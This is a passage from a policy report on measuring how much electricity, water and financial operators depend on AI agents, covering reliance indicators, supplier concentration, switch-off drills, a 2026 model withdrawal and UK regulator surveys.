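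Providers also have commercial reasons to object, because sector totals would show competitors where a company is winning customers. To limit the disclosure of commercially sensitive information, Chatterji and colleagues used only a random sample of OpenAI's matched accounts, even though their paper reports aggregate results. The bill excludes trade secrets and exempts submissions from freedom of information requests.

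The security objection is more serious for infrastructure than for most industries. A table showing which model most water companies use, and for what, would help an attacker choose a target. Keeping the table confidential would reduce this risk, but a government database of such tables would be worth stealing. An agency could limit the damage from a theft by collecting broad ranges instead of exact counts and leaving the detailed logs with providers.

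Better official surveys are an alternative to provider records. The Office of Senator Kelly (2026) summarises the AI DATA Act, a bill that would strengthen existing federal labour market surveys so they can track the effects of AI. Surveys can cover operators that use several providers or run their own models, and can ask who would take over if an agent stopped, but they still depend on what respondents know.

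Confidential reporting to a statistical agency looks more useful than either a public database or surveys alone. Most of the objections concern publication, and the agency could suppress any total that covers too few operators. But it would need to know which operators each provider serves. If three providers each report 40 water companies as customers, the total could be from 40 to 120, depending on how many companies use more than one provider. The agency could find the actual number by matching customer names or identifiers across the three reports, but the Senate bill would prevent this because it would not let submissions identify an employer.

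## Measuring how far an operator relies on its agents

Model providers' records measure deployment but not reliance, which depends on an operator's equipment, staff and contracts. Most measures of reliance therefore have to come from the operator.

### Six components of reliance

No single number captures reliance, but an operator can measure six parts of it.

| Component | Candidate indicator | Data source | How it can mislead |
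|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality of the function | Customers who would lose service if the function stopped for an hour, a day or a week | Continuity plans, register of agents | Operators assess themselves, each by its own standard |
| Share of work handled | Agent's share of one type of decision, by number and by volume | Workflow logs | Decisions that staff approve without checking look like human ones |
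| Authority to act | Share of changes to operational systems that agents make without approval | Permissions, action logs | An agent that can only advise may still steer the people who act |
| Time to step in | Time before an action does harm, minus the time needed to notice and correct it | Alarm logs, engineering data | Averages hide the worst hour of the year |
| Substitutability | Hours needed to restore the function without the agent | Drills, exit plans | The fallback may depend on the same model or cloud |
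| Human skill | Share of each shift that has recently done the job by hand | Shift records, simulator tests | Training certificates outlast the skill |

How critical a function is depends on how long it is out. If a payroll agent stops for a day, no customer notices, but a month without pay could leave a power station short of staff. EU rules published on EUR-Lex already require financial firms assessing technology suppliers to consider how critical the supported function is and how an interruption would affect the continuity of services.

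The share of work needs two measures because agents often get the routine cases. Suppose a water company's agent handles 950 of 1,000 leak reports a month and passes the other 50 to staff. If those 50 include every burst main and account for 70% of the lost water, the agent handles 95% of the reports but only 30% of the problem. (These figures are invented.)

IDC advises boards to ask how much authority they have delegated instead of how many agents they have. It suggests tracking the share of critical workflows that require human approval and the number of outside suppliers each critical workflow depends on. Human approval is a weak safeguard if a faulty agent also chooses the evidence the approver sees.

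The margin for stepping in is *M* = *T*ₕ − (*T*ₙ + *T*꜀), where *T*ₕ is the time before an action does harm, *T*ₙ the time staff take to notice it and *T*꜀ the time they take to correct it. In an invented example, an agent wrongly closes a valve that feeds a hospital, whose own tank lasts 40 minutes. Control room staff notice after 15 minutes and need 20 more to reopen the valve, which leaves a margin of 5 minutes. At night, staff take 30 minutes to notice, so they reopen the valve 10 minutes after the tank runs out.

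Skill at running a plant by hand has to be measured separately for each shift. A company could truthfully report that 12 operators are trained to do it, even if only two have done so in the past year. If both work days, the share of night-shift operators with recent practice is zero.

### How long a replacement takes

The Pentagon's attempt to replace Anthropic's model Claude shows why the question "how long would it take to switch?" is ambiguous. In February 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). Earlier that month, an official had conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rival companies were behind in specialised government applications (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*,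 2026).

Each step of the replacement takes a different amount of time. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. New contracts took about nine weeks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that the Pentagon signed agreements on 1 May with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

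Except for the contract dates, these are estimates, and a contractor may have reasons to stress the difficulty of switching. But an operator asked about switching time could truthfully answer either "minutes" or "18 months". A form should therefore ask how long it would take to get a replacement working in production, with trained staff and all the necessary approvals.

### Two invented water companies

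Suppose two water companies each supply 200,000 people from one treatment works. Company A has 40 agents, and Company B has one.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 40 | 1 |
| Role of the agent in chlorine dosing | Recommends a dose, which an operator enters | Sets the dose itself |
| Treated water in the tank | 4 hours' supply | 4 hours' supply |
| Time to start dosing by hand | 20 minutes, timed in last month's drill | 12 hours, until a contractor arrives |
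| Staff test the treated water by hand | Every hour | Once a day |

If the dosing agent stops, the company has to shut the works until someone can set the dose. Customers draw on the tank in the meantime. The loss of service is

*L* = *N* × max(0, *R* − *B*),

where *N* is the number of people supplied, *R* is the recovery time and *B* is the time that the tank lasts. Company A recovers in 20 minutes, well before the tank runs out, so its loss is zero. Company B's loss is 200,000 × (12 − 4) = 1.6 million person-hours without water.

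The agent could also keep running but set the wrong dose. If water takes four hours to pass through the tank, Company A, which tests hourly, will find the problem at least three hours before the water reaches anyone. Company B might not find it for 24 hours, by which time customers could have been drinking badly treated water for 20 hours.

A has 40 agents and B has one, so a count of agents would rank A first, although B relies far more on its agent. If B taught its own staff to dose by hand within three hours, its loss from a stoppage would fall to zero.

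Company A's zero also has a weakness, because its drill switched off only the dosing agent. If all 40 agents use the same model and stop together, the person who should be dosing by hand may be busy with alarms that another agent normally sorts. If that stretched the recovery time to five hours, A would lose 200,000 person-hours. Operators should therefore measure substitutability for groups of agents that could fail together, as well as for each agent.

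### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

Financial regulators have done the most work on indicators of this kind. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, set out a long list in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report covers AI in general but lists agentic AI as a type to record separately.

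The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, mostly by surveying financial firms. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none more often. Over a third of the respondents with supervisory powers had regular supervisory reporting on AI.

Authorities covered reliance much less well. A few asked firms how many of their AI applications were critical or how material each use was, and these measures mostly depended on the firms' own judgement. The Board found little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth. Respondents named three main obstacles: inconsistent definitions, cost, and the difficulty of assessing criticality. As an example of inconsistent definitions, some firms classify an outside model they have modified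 as third-party, while others call it internally developed. The survey is almost two years old and many authorities planned to collect more data, so practice may have improved since.

The Board divides its indicators into direct ones and proxies. Its direct indicators of adoption are:

- inventories of AI uses, broken down by financial activity, type of AI and importance to the business
- the share of institutions using AI, by use, model and size of institution
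- qualitative information on adoption from firms and public documents.

The proxies are patent applications, AI-related jobs, and spending on technology or research. These would be poor measures of a water company's reliance on agents, because the company can buy an AI agent for chemical dosing without filing a patent or hiring an AI specialist.

The Board also suggests indicators for specific vulnerabilities. For cyber risk, these are counts of AI-related attacks and incidents, including those at suppliers. For fraud and disinformation, they are counts of cases and analysis of customer complaints. For the quality and governance of models, they are the share of AI models in firms' model inventories, trends in supervisors' findings and the degree of automated decision-making. This last indicator would be easy to apply to a control room, where it corresponds to authority to act.

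The Board also worries that firms using similar models could all buy or sell at once. It says no direct measures of this are available and proposes proxies, such as the number of institutions using each pre-trained model and the statistical association between AI adoption and price movements. Price movements are of little use for assessing a water network. Electricity markets are more like financial markets, because agents that control many batteries could all respond to the same price in the same way.

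The Board considers a supplier's service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations. It advises reassessing this periodically, because criticality changes with how much the service is used and what substitutes are available. The table shows the Board's indicators of dependence on suppliers and how they could apply to utilities.

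| Area | The Board's indicators | Use in power or water |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party relationships | Shares of AI applications that come from third parties, use pre-trained models or run off the premises; notices of incidents at suppliers | Carry over directly. The off-premises share also indicates what an operator would lose by isolating itself from outside networks |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical third-party applications; AI services named in recovery plans or maps of interdependencies | Carry over if "critical" refers to loss of supply and not only to the company's survival |
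| Concentration | Critical services per supplier or group of connected suppliers; market shares; exposure to particular countries | Carry over, with shares weighted by people served or electricity supplied |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of competing services; cost and time of switching; number of competitors; number of firms using vertically integrated systems | Switching time carries over. General rankings of models don't show whether another model can dose water safely |
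| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI; their share of the sector's assets | Needs a different weight, such as people served or generating capacity |

The list doesn't cover how much time a person has to step in or whether staff can still do the work by hand, so a utility regulator would have to add both. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a faulty model at a bank, which might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, with a faulty control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water. This somewhat understates the risk at banks, since a failure in payments can also do serious harm. But a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, whereas a water company can't recall unsafe water that people have already drunk.

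### Measuring concentration up the supply chain

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is a standard measure of concentration. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

A single supplier gives a figure of 10,000, and many tiny suppliers give one close to zero. Squaring the shares makes large ones count for more, so two suppliers with 50% each give 5,000, while a 90%–10% split gives 8,200.

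Suppose ten water companies of equal size each buy a dosing agent from a different supplier. Six of the agents run on one model, three on a second and one on a third. Eight are hosted by one cloud provider and two by another.

| What the index measures | Shares of people served | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent products | Ten at 10% | 1,000 |
| Models | 60%, 30%, 10% | 4,600 |
| Clouds | 80%, 20% | 6,800 |

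Although the sector has ten suppliers, an outage at the larger cloud could stop the dosing agents that serve 80% of the people. Such concentration is plausible because nearly all leading agent products depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that people use. It judged chips the most concentrated layer in 2025. But clouds and models matter more for keeping services running from hour to hour, because a cloud outage stops agents immediately, while a chip shortage mostly delays new capacity. An operator could remove its dependence on a cloud by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines, but it would still share the model's flaws with every other operator that uses it.

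The operator's supplier often holds the information needed for the lower rows of the table. EU financial firms have to keep a register of their technology contracts, and the implementing rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) are meant to capture the full supply chain, including suppliers that sit behind another company in the same group. According to a guide by the software vendor SureCloud, the register also records whether a service can be substituted, whether the firm has an exit plan and who the material subcontractors for critical functions are. SureCloud describes subcontracting as consistently the hardest part to complete accurately. The Board notes that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, so a register of contracts could miss them.

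Where operators don't know which model they use, a regulator can still calculate a range for the index. Suppose one model serves 40% of people, another serves 30%, and the remaining 30% is unknown. If the first model serves all of the unknown 30%, the index is 70² + 30² = 5,800. If many small suppliers share it, the index is just above 40² + 30² = 2,500. A range this wide is a good reason to question the operators that left the field blank.

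The index also doesn't measure whether operators could switch. Two sectors could both score 4,600 even if one had manual fallbacks everywhere and the other had none. Regulators should calculate the index for critical functions only and publish it next to recovery times. UK regulators already ask financial firms to name their main cloud, model and data suppliers separately, and utilities would need the same kind of breakdown.

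### Switching the agent off

A drill measures recovery directly. The operator disables the agent at a chosen time and records when staff notice, when a person takes over and when the backlog is cleared. In a hypothetical drill, a water company disables its alarm-sorting agent at 10 p.m. Staff notice at 10.25, take over at 10.50 and clear the last waiting alarm at 2 a.m. The company could report a recovery time of 50 minutes or four hours, so the indicator has to specify whether recovery ends when a person takes over or when the backlog is cleared.

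The quality of the work matters as well as the time. If staff dealt with 45 of that night's 60 alarms within the target time, their rate is 75%, which the company can compare with the agent's usual rate. It can also repeat the drill every quarter under the same conditions to see whether the result gets worse as experienced staff leave.

Drills often make an operator look better prepared than it is. Managers who know the date may put their best people on shift. A one-hour drill won't reveal a backlog that becomes unmanageable on the second day. For safety, drills also tend to take place when demand is low, but an agent may be hardest to replace during a storm. An operator can reduce these problems by choosing the shift at random and rehearsing the most dangerous conditions on a simulator.

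Some drills should also cut the site's outside connections. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, and that those services increasingly depend on AI. A blackout could disable the data centre or phone network that supports the agent a power company planned to use to restore supply. Disabling the agent's login on a normal day wouldn't reveal whether the fallback needs the same network.

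To test whether staff would catch an agent's wrong action, trainers can plant mistaken recommendations in a simulator and count how many the staff reject. Stopping the agent doesn't test this. Trainers need to plant many errors. If staff catch all ten planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 0.05. With 100 planted errors and no misses, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

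### Learning from outages

Real outages can test how far operators rely on their agents, even operators that would never agree to a drill. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and bid-ask spreads, which are the gaps between buyers' and sellers' prices. The approach requires only the times of the outages and a frequent measure of activity, so no survey is needed. A water regulator could compare repair times during outages with those at the same hour on other days. The comparison has to allow for the possibility that outages are more common when demand is high, since operators may also be busier then.

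Total output can miss some effects of an outage. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that found no significant overall effect of Italy's temporary ChatGPT ban on the quantity or quality of Italian GitHub users' output. Less experienced users did better without it, but developers closed notably fewer issues. Diaries can record workarounds and extra hours, which such counts leave out. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries to study knowledge workers who had lost access to language models.

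### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government order removed Anthropic's two most advanced models for 19 days. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cyber defence. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government's approval on 26 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's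 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

This is a useful natural experiment because the date had nothing to do with how well any customer was working. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used it to study software developers. Hua followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used an older model, Opus 4.8, and never Fable 5. She measured the share of their pull requests that a project accepted, or merged, within seven days.

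Her method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. If the Fable 5 users' merge rate fell by three points during the withdrawal and the other developers' fell by two (invented figures), she would attribute one point of the fall to the loss of the model. This is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

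Fable 5's share of the affected group's pull requests fell from 82% to under 1% during the withdrawal, and most of the work moved to Opus 4.8. After access returned, Fable 5's share rose to only 27%. The developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 after access returned. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

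However, the merge rate had little room to change. Before the release, developers in the affected group already merged about 93% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, so a merge mainly shows that the author considered the work finished. Developers may also have spent longer on each task without Fable 5, which these data wouldn't show. The main analysis covers only pull requests whose descriptions name the model, about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code. But a check on all of the same developers' pull requests gave a similar result.

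The study measures how easily developers could replace one model with another from the same company, rather than how much they relied on agents, because they still had a capable agent. Withdrawing every model at once might have had a very different effect.

The timing also limits what anyone could learn, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to close a night desk or forget how to do a job. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged a substantial impact on businesses unlikely because most had not yet built the model into their products and services. But a writer for ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* had to stop a development workflow because the older models were much less accurate at it. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in June and later recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, but a supplier's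 revenue doesn't show whether its customers' services suffered.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the withdrawal's effect on an electricity, water, health or transport operator. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reported security specialists' advice that people who protect operational technology don't need Mythos. If the specialists are right, losing it would have done little harm, but nobody has tested this on operators' records.

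A researcher could start with the organisations that used Mythos 5. JPMorgan Chase, Amazon Web Services and more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure had been given access to an earlier version (GARP, 2026). Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before other partners did, so a researcher could compare how many software flaws each group found and fixed per week. The time between the two groups regaining access was short, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

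Regulators could prepare a short form in advance and send it to operators within days of the next model withdrawal. Operators would report which agents lost their model, whether those agents switched to another automatically, how long any interruption lasted, who did the work in the meantime and which tasks were late. Operators that had no interruption should answer too, so that regulators can calculate how common interruptions were.

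## Financial services: what repeated surveys show

The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed financial firms about AI four times, in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The latest survey is more informative about reliance than most surveys of agents, because it covered how much firms let their agents do, which suppliers they use and whether they could stop using those suppliers.

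### The 2024 and 2026 surveys

The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, says it was voluntary and covered agentic AI. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Most of the detailed results, including those on agents, come from those 105 firms. The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents.

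Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Most of these agents recommend actions, while people make the decisions and carry them out. Fewer than 10% of firms used or planned to use agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

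| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 118 firms | 196 firms, 105 of them to the full survey |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Firms that have deployed agents | No separate figure | 80% |
| Highest autonomy | 2% of use cases | 2% of firms |
| AI supplied by third parties | 33% of use cases | 39% of systems |
| Highly material AI supplied by third parties | About 33% of use cases | 53% of systems |
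| Three largest cloud providers | 73% of named providers | 79% of reported relationships |
| Three largest model providers | 44% of named providers | 54% of reported relationships |

"Materiality" is the firm's own rating of how much a use of AI matters. In 2024, third parties supplied a third of all use cases, and 16% of those were highly material, the same proportion as among all use cases. Third parties therefore also supplied 33% of the highly material use cases.

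The series first gave a separate figure for agents in the round after 2024, so it has only one data point on them and can't yet show how fast their use is growing.

### Changes in who answered

The share of firms using AI rose by 11 percentage points between the two surveys, but some of that rise could come from a different mix of respondents. In the 2024 survey, 75% of the 118 respondents used AI. The 37 insurers and international banks among them had a rate of about 95%, which implies a rate of about 66% for the other 81 firms. If insurers and international banks had instead made up half of the respondents, the overall share would have been about 80%, even with the same rates of AI use in each group.

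The regulators could remove most of this effect by separately publishing results for firms that answered both surveys. They could also weight each group of firms by its share of the sector, so that the total would not change just because more insurers responded in one year.

The 86% for AI is a share of all 196 respondents, but the 80% for agents is a share of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so about 84 firms reported having agents. Among all respondents, the share with agents would be 43% if none of the other 91 had them and 86% if every firm that used AI also had them. Firms that use a lot of AI may have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire, so that share is probably below 80%.

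Repeated surveys can also show whether firms follow through on their plans. In 2022, 58% of respondents used AI and another 14% planned to, for a total of 72%. Two years later, 75% used it. In 2024, another 10% planned to start within three years, for a total of 85%, and by 2026, 86% used it. Changes in who responded may explain part of the increase, but firms' plans for AI have not been wildly optimistic. This makes the plans of the 14% that intend to deploy agents within a year more credible than most statements of intent.

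### The same 2% with two meanings

In 2024 the Bank of England found that 2% of AI use cases had fully autonomous decision-making. In 2026, 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. The matching figures don't show that nothing changed in two years, because the first is a share of use cases and the second is a share of firms.

Suppose 100 firms each have 20 uses of AI. If 2% of the uses are fully autonomous, that makes 40 uses, which could be spread over 40 firms or concentrated in two. If 2% of the firms have a fully autonomous use, that makes two firms, which could have one such use each or 20 each. The same "2%" is therefore compatible with anything from 2 to 40 autonomous uses, and from 2 to 40 firms. (All of these numbers are invented.)

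The 2024 figure also mostly covered AI other than agents. The most common type of model, with 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees to do one fixed job. A model of this type that blocks suspicious card payments without human approval could count as fully autonomous, but it isn't an agent. One of the Bank's charts is also unclear, because its title refers to a percentage of use cases and its subtitle to a percentage of firms.

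The 2026 figure of 2% represents only two of the 105 firms. Even if the 105 had been a random sample of the sector, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Lewis Silkin reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. If one of the two firms is among those ten, its agents could handle far more business than the 2% figure suggests.

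The weight of the top ten affects every result expressed as a share of systems. Third parties supplied 53% of highly material systems in 2026, up from about a third of use cases in 2024. The increase could mean that the whole sector has become more dependent on suppliers, that a few large banks bought a lot of software, or even that one bank started listing each part of a purchased product separately. Publishing the median firm's share next to the total would help distinguish these explanations.

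Some categories also changed. Generative AI accounted for 56% of systems in 2026. The nearest figure for 2024 is the 17% of use cases that relied on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The two categories overlap heavily, so the rise is probably real, but subtracting 17 from 56 doesn't give its size.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of suppliers' squared percentage shares) can't be calculated exactly from the combined share of the top three, but that share does put limits on it. The three largest providers of model APIs have 54% of reported relationships. The index is lowest if each of the three has 18% and many tiny suppliers share the rest:

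3 × 18² = 972.

It is highest if one provider has almost all of the 54%. The second and third providers are then tiny, and every other provider must be at least as small, so only the largest one contributes much:

54² = 2,916.

The same method gives the ranges for cloud providers and for 2024.

| | Share of the top three | Lowest index | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, 2024 | 44% | 650 | 1,940 |
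| Models, 2026 | 54% | 970 | 2,900 |
| Cloud, 2024 | 73% | 1,780 | 5,330 |
| Cloud, 2026 | 79% | 2,080 | 6,240 |

The ranges are too wide to support many conclusions. The ranges for models in 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the index could have fallen even though the top three's share rose by ten points. That would have happened if one provider had dominated in 2024 and three equal ones had replaced it by 2026. The 2026 ranges for cloud and models also overlap slightly, although cloud is very likely more concentrated.

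Publishing the three shares separately would narrow the range a lot. If they were 30%, 15% and 9% (invented figures), no other provider could have more than 9%, and the index would be between about 1,210 and 1,610.

The basis of the shares may also have changed. In 2024 the survey asked firms to list their top three providers each of cloud, models and data, and the Bank calculated shares of all the providers named. The 2026 figures are shares of reported relationships, and those for models cover APIs. If firms could report more relationships in 2026, more small suppliers would probably have appeared, which would tend to lower the share of the top three. The real rise would then be larger than the published one.

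### Why a relationship is a poor measure of dependence

Both sets of shares count every relationship once, whatever the supplier does for the firm. Suppose ten firms each have one model supplier. Eight small brokers use supplier A to draft emails, one insurer uses supplier B to summarise claims, and a bank that handles half the country's card payments uses supplier C to screen them. Supplier A has 80% of the relationships and C has 10%, but a fault at C could hold up half of all card payments, while a fault at A would delay some emails. (The firms and figures are invented.)

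The largest providers' share of relationships can also rise when firms become safer. Suppose 79 of 100 cloud relationships are with the three largest providers, and ten banks then each add another of those three as a backup. The three providers' share rises to 89 of 110, or 81%, although the ten banks are now better able to survive an outage.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) shows that financial firms commonly use several suppliers. It found that 76% used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google, 35% from Anthropic and 15% from DeepSeek. These percentages add up to 183%, so the average firm used at least 1.8 providers. They are shares of firms rather than of supplier relationships, so they can't go into the index. They also don't show whether a firm's second provider could take over from the first or does an unrelated job.

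The British regulators already have some of the data they need for a better measure, because the 2026 survey asked firms to classify their supplier relationships. Lewis Silkin reports that firms rated many of their cloud relationships both highly critical and difficult to replace. The regulators could recalculate the 79% using only those relationships, and weight each one by the value of payments or the number of customers that depend on it.

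The Bank of England is already concerned about shared suppliers. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) linked advances in AI agents and open-weight models to deeper connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

### Why other surveys give different figures

Other surveys of financial firms give much lower figures for agents than 80%. The Cambridge centre's worldwide survey found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026) reports 62%. Hong Kong's securities regulator found that 30% of the institutions it surveyed used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, according to the Chinese-language HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared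 for agentic AI* covers a survey of British banks by a company that sells core banking software.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulators, 2026 | 105 firms | Has deployed agents | 80% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January–March 2026 | 340 professionals worldwide | Organisation uses agents, broadly defined | 62% |
| Cambridge, 2026 | Financial firms worldwide | Uses agentic AI | 52% |
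| Hong Kong regulator, July–August 2026 | 20 large institutions and 78 local affiliates | Uses agentic AI in its business, excluding pilots | 30% |
| SaaScada, March 2026 | 150 innovation leaders at UK banks | Uses any AI in core operations or decisions | 31% |

The choice of which firms to survey can greatly change the measured adoption rate, even within one country. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites the government's telephone survey from early 2025, in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The regulators' survey had found about 75% a few months earlier. The telephone survey included small businesses and real estate firms, while 68 of the regulators' 118 respondents were banks. Small advisers and brokers are numerous, but a bank that stopped working would affect far more people, so the regulators' population is more useful for questions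 about critical infrastructure.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) surveyed people rather than firms, so two colleagues at the same bank would count separately. The Alliance recruited respondents through its own membership, partner organisations and industry events, and they also included staff of cloud providers, professional associations and regulators. The sponsor, Anjuna, sells software for controlling agents. The survey's definition of an agent included simple task bots, which raises the share of respondents reporting agent use. However, 11% of respondents were unsure whether their organisation used agents. If all of those organisations did, the share would be 73%.

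A likely reason for Hong Kong's low result of 30% is that the regulator counted pilots separately. Adding the pilots brings the total to 55%, close to the 52% from Cambridge, which may include pilots too. The regulator may also have defined agents more strictly. Firm size and timing can't explain the low result, because the regulator chose large institutions and surveyed them later in the year than the Cloud Security Alliance did. Every percentage that HK01 reports is a multiple of five, which suggests that the results describe the 20 large institutions. In that case, the 30% represents only six institutions.

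SaaScada asked about a broader technology than the British regulators did, but a narrower use of it. A bank that uses agents only to help its programmers would count towards the regulators' 80% but not SaaScada's 31%. SaaScada also excluded banks with balance sheets above £100 billion, and it has a commercial interest in finding that banks' existing systems are inadequate.

The surveys' figures are much closer for high autonomy. Among organisations with agents, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 7% gave them no autonomy, 55% let them perform tasks under active human oversight, 33% let them act independently in low-risk situations, and 5% let them do so even on critical matters. That 5% is about 3% of all respondents, close to the 2% in the British survey. The definitions differ and both figures come from only a handful of responses, but neither survey suggests that firms commonly let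 agents make critical decisions.

In its press release, the Alliance instead emphasises that 93% of organisations with agents grant them "some form of autonomy". Most of that 93% are the 55% whose agents work under active human oversight.

### How far financial firms rely on agents

The surveys are good evidence that agents are widespread in large financial firms and that few of these firms let them take important actions alone. Evidence from other industries is less reassuring. In EY's survey, 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions, about double the British survey's upper limit, which includes planned deployments. Paying a supplier's invoice would count as a financial transaction, and is a much smaller step than letting an agent move customers' money, but a regulator should still check the survey answers against firms' permission records.

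Stein's payments monitor showed that public tools already let agents make payments, so firms' caution and the rules they work under must be much of what limits firms' use of agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in June that firms mostly used autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly. According to CNA, she also considered it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes.

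Giving an agent narrow authority also doesn't guarantee low reliance on it, because staff may accept its recommendations without much checking. The 2026 survey found that controls such as human approval and review before deployment were common, while continuous monitoring and periodic review were much less common. Some firms may therefore be reporting the oversight they designed without knowing how much of it still takes place.

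Firms also understand purchased systems less well than their own. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% for third-party systems. The Legal 500 reports that for highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Staff who don't understand a system will probably take longer to notice its mistakes, which leaves less time to step in.

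The evidence is weakest on substitutability. Only a minority of firms in the British survey had tested their plans for leaving a supplier, and an untested plan is weak evidence that a firm could switch. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey report gives 37% as the share of respondents that had introduced exit or contingency plans for cloud services, but that figure applies only to the 48% of organisations that had changed their cloud strategy in the past year. The share of all respondents is therefore about 18%, although this would not include organisations that already had a plan.

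Many banks could still fall back on their staff if an AI agent failed. In SaaScada's survey, 37–42% of banks relied heavily on manual work for tasks such as processing standing orders and calculating daily interest, and only 10–13% had fully automated them. Banks can't yet depend on agents for work their staff do by hand. This protection will shrink as they automate, and a survey with questions only about AI won't detect the change.

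The results also contain the least data on the firms that most resemble infrastructure. Banks and insurers made up 87 of the 118 respondents in 2024. The other 31 fell into three groups, one of which combined exchanges, payment companies and market infrastructure operators with credit reference agencies. That group had the lowest use of AI, at 57%. The headline figures weight every respondent equally, even though a failure at one payment operator could stop transfers between many banks.

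The definition of materiality has a similar gap. The Bank of England told firms in 2024 to consider factors such as financial exposure, the number of customers affected and the possible effect on their own solvency. These factors capture little of the harm to other firms. A small payment processor could rate an agent as moderately important to its own finances even if hundreds of employers needed that agent to pay wages on time.

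The regulators may soon have better evidence on failures, because the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. To turn those reports into a failure rate, the regulators would need to know how many actions the agents took, so they should ask for that number in the next survey. They should also ask when each firm last switched off its most important agent and how long staff took to restore the service. The regulators could make the answers compulsory for payment operators, whose failures spread furthest.

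## Energy, water, health, transport, telecoms and government: what the data show

British regulators asked financial firms about agents, suppliers and exit plans in a single survey, and no other critical sector appears to have an equivalent. One survey of American electricity companies separates agents from other AI, and the US federal government publishes a list of thousands of its own uses of AI. In water, health, transport and telecoms, the available counts mostly cover something other than agents, such as approved products or automation in general.

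### Electricity companies outside the control room

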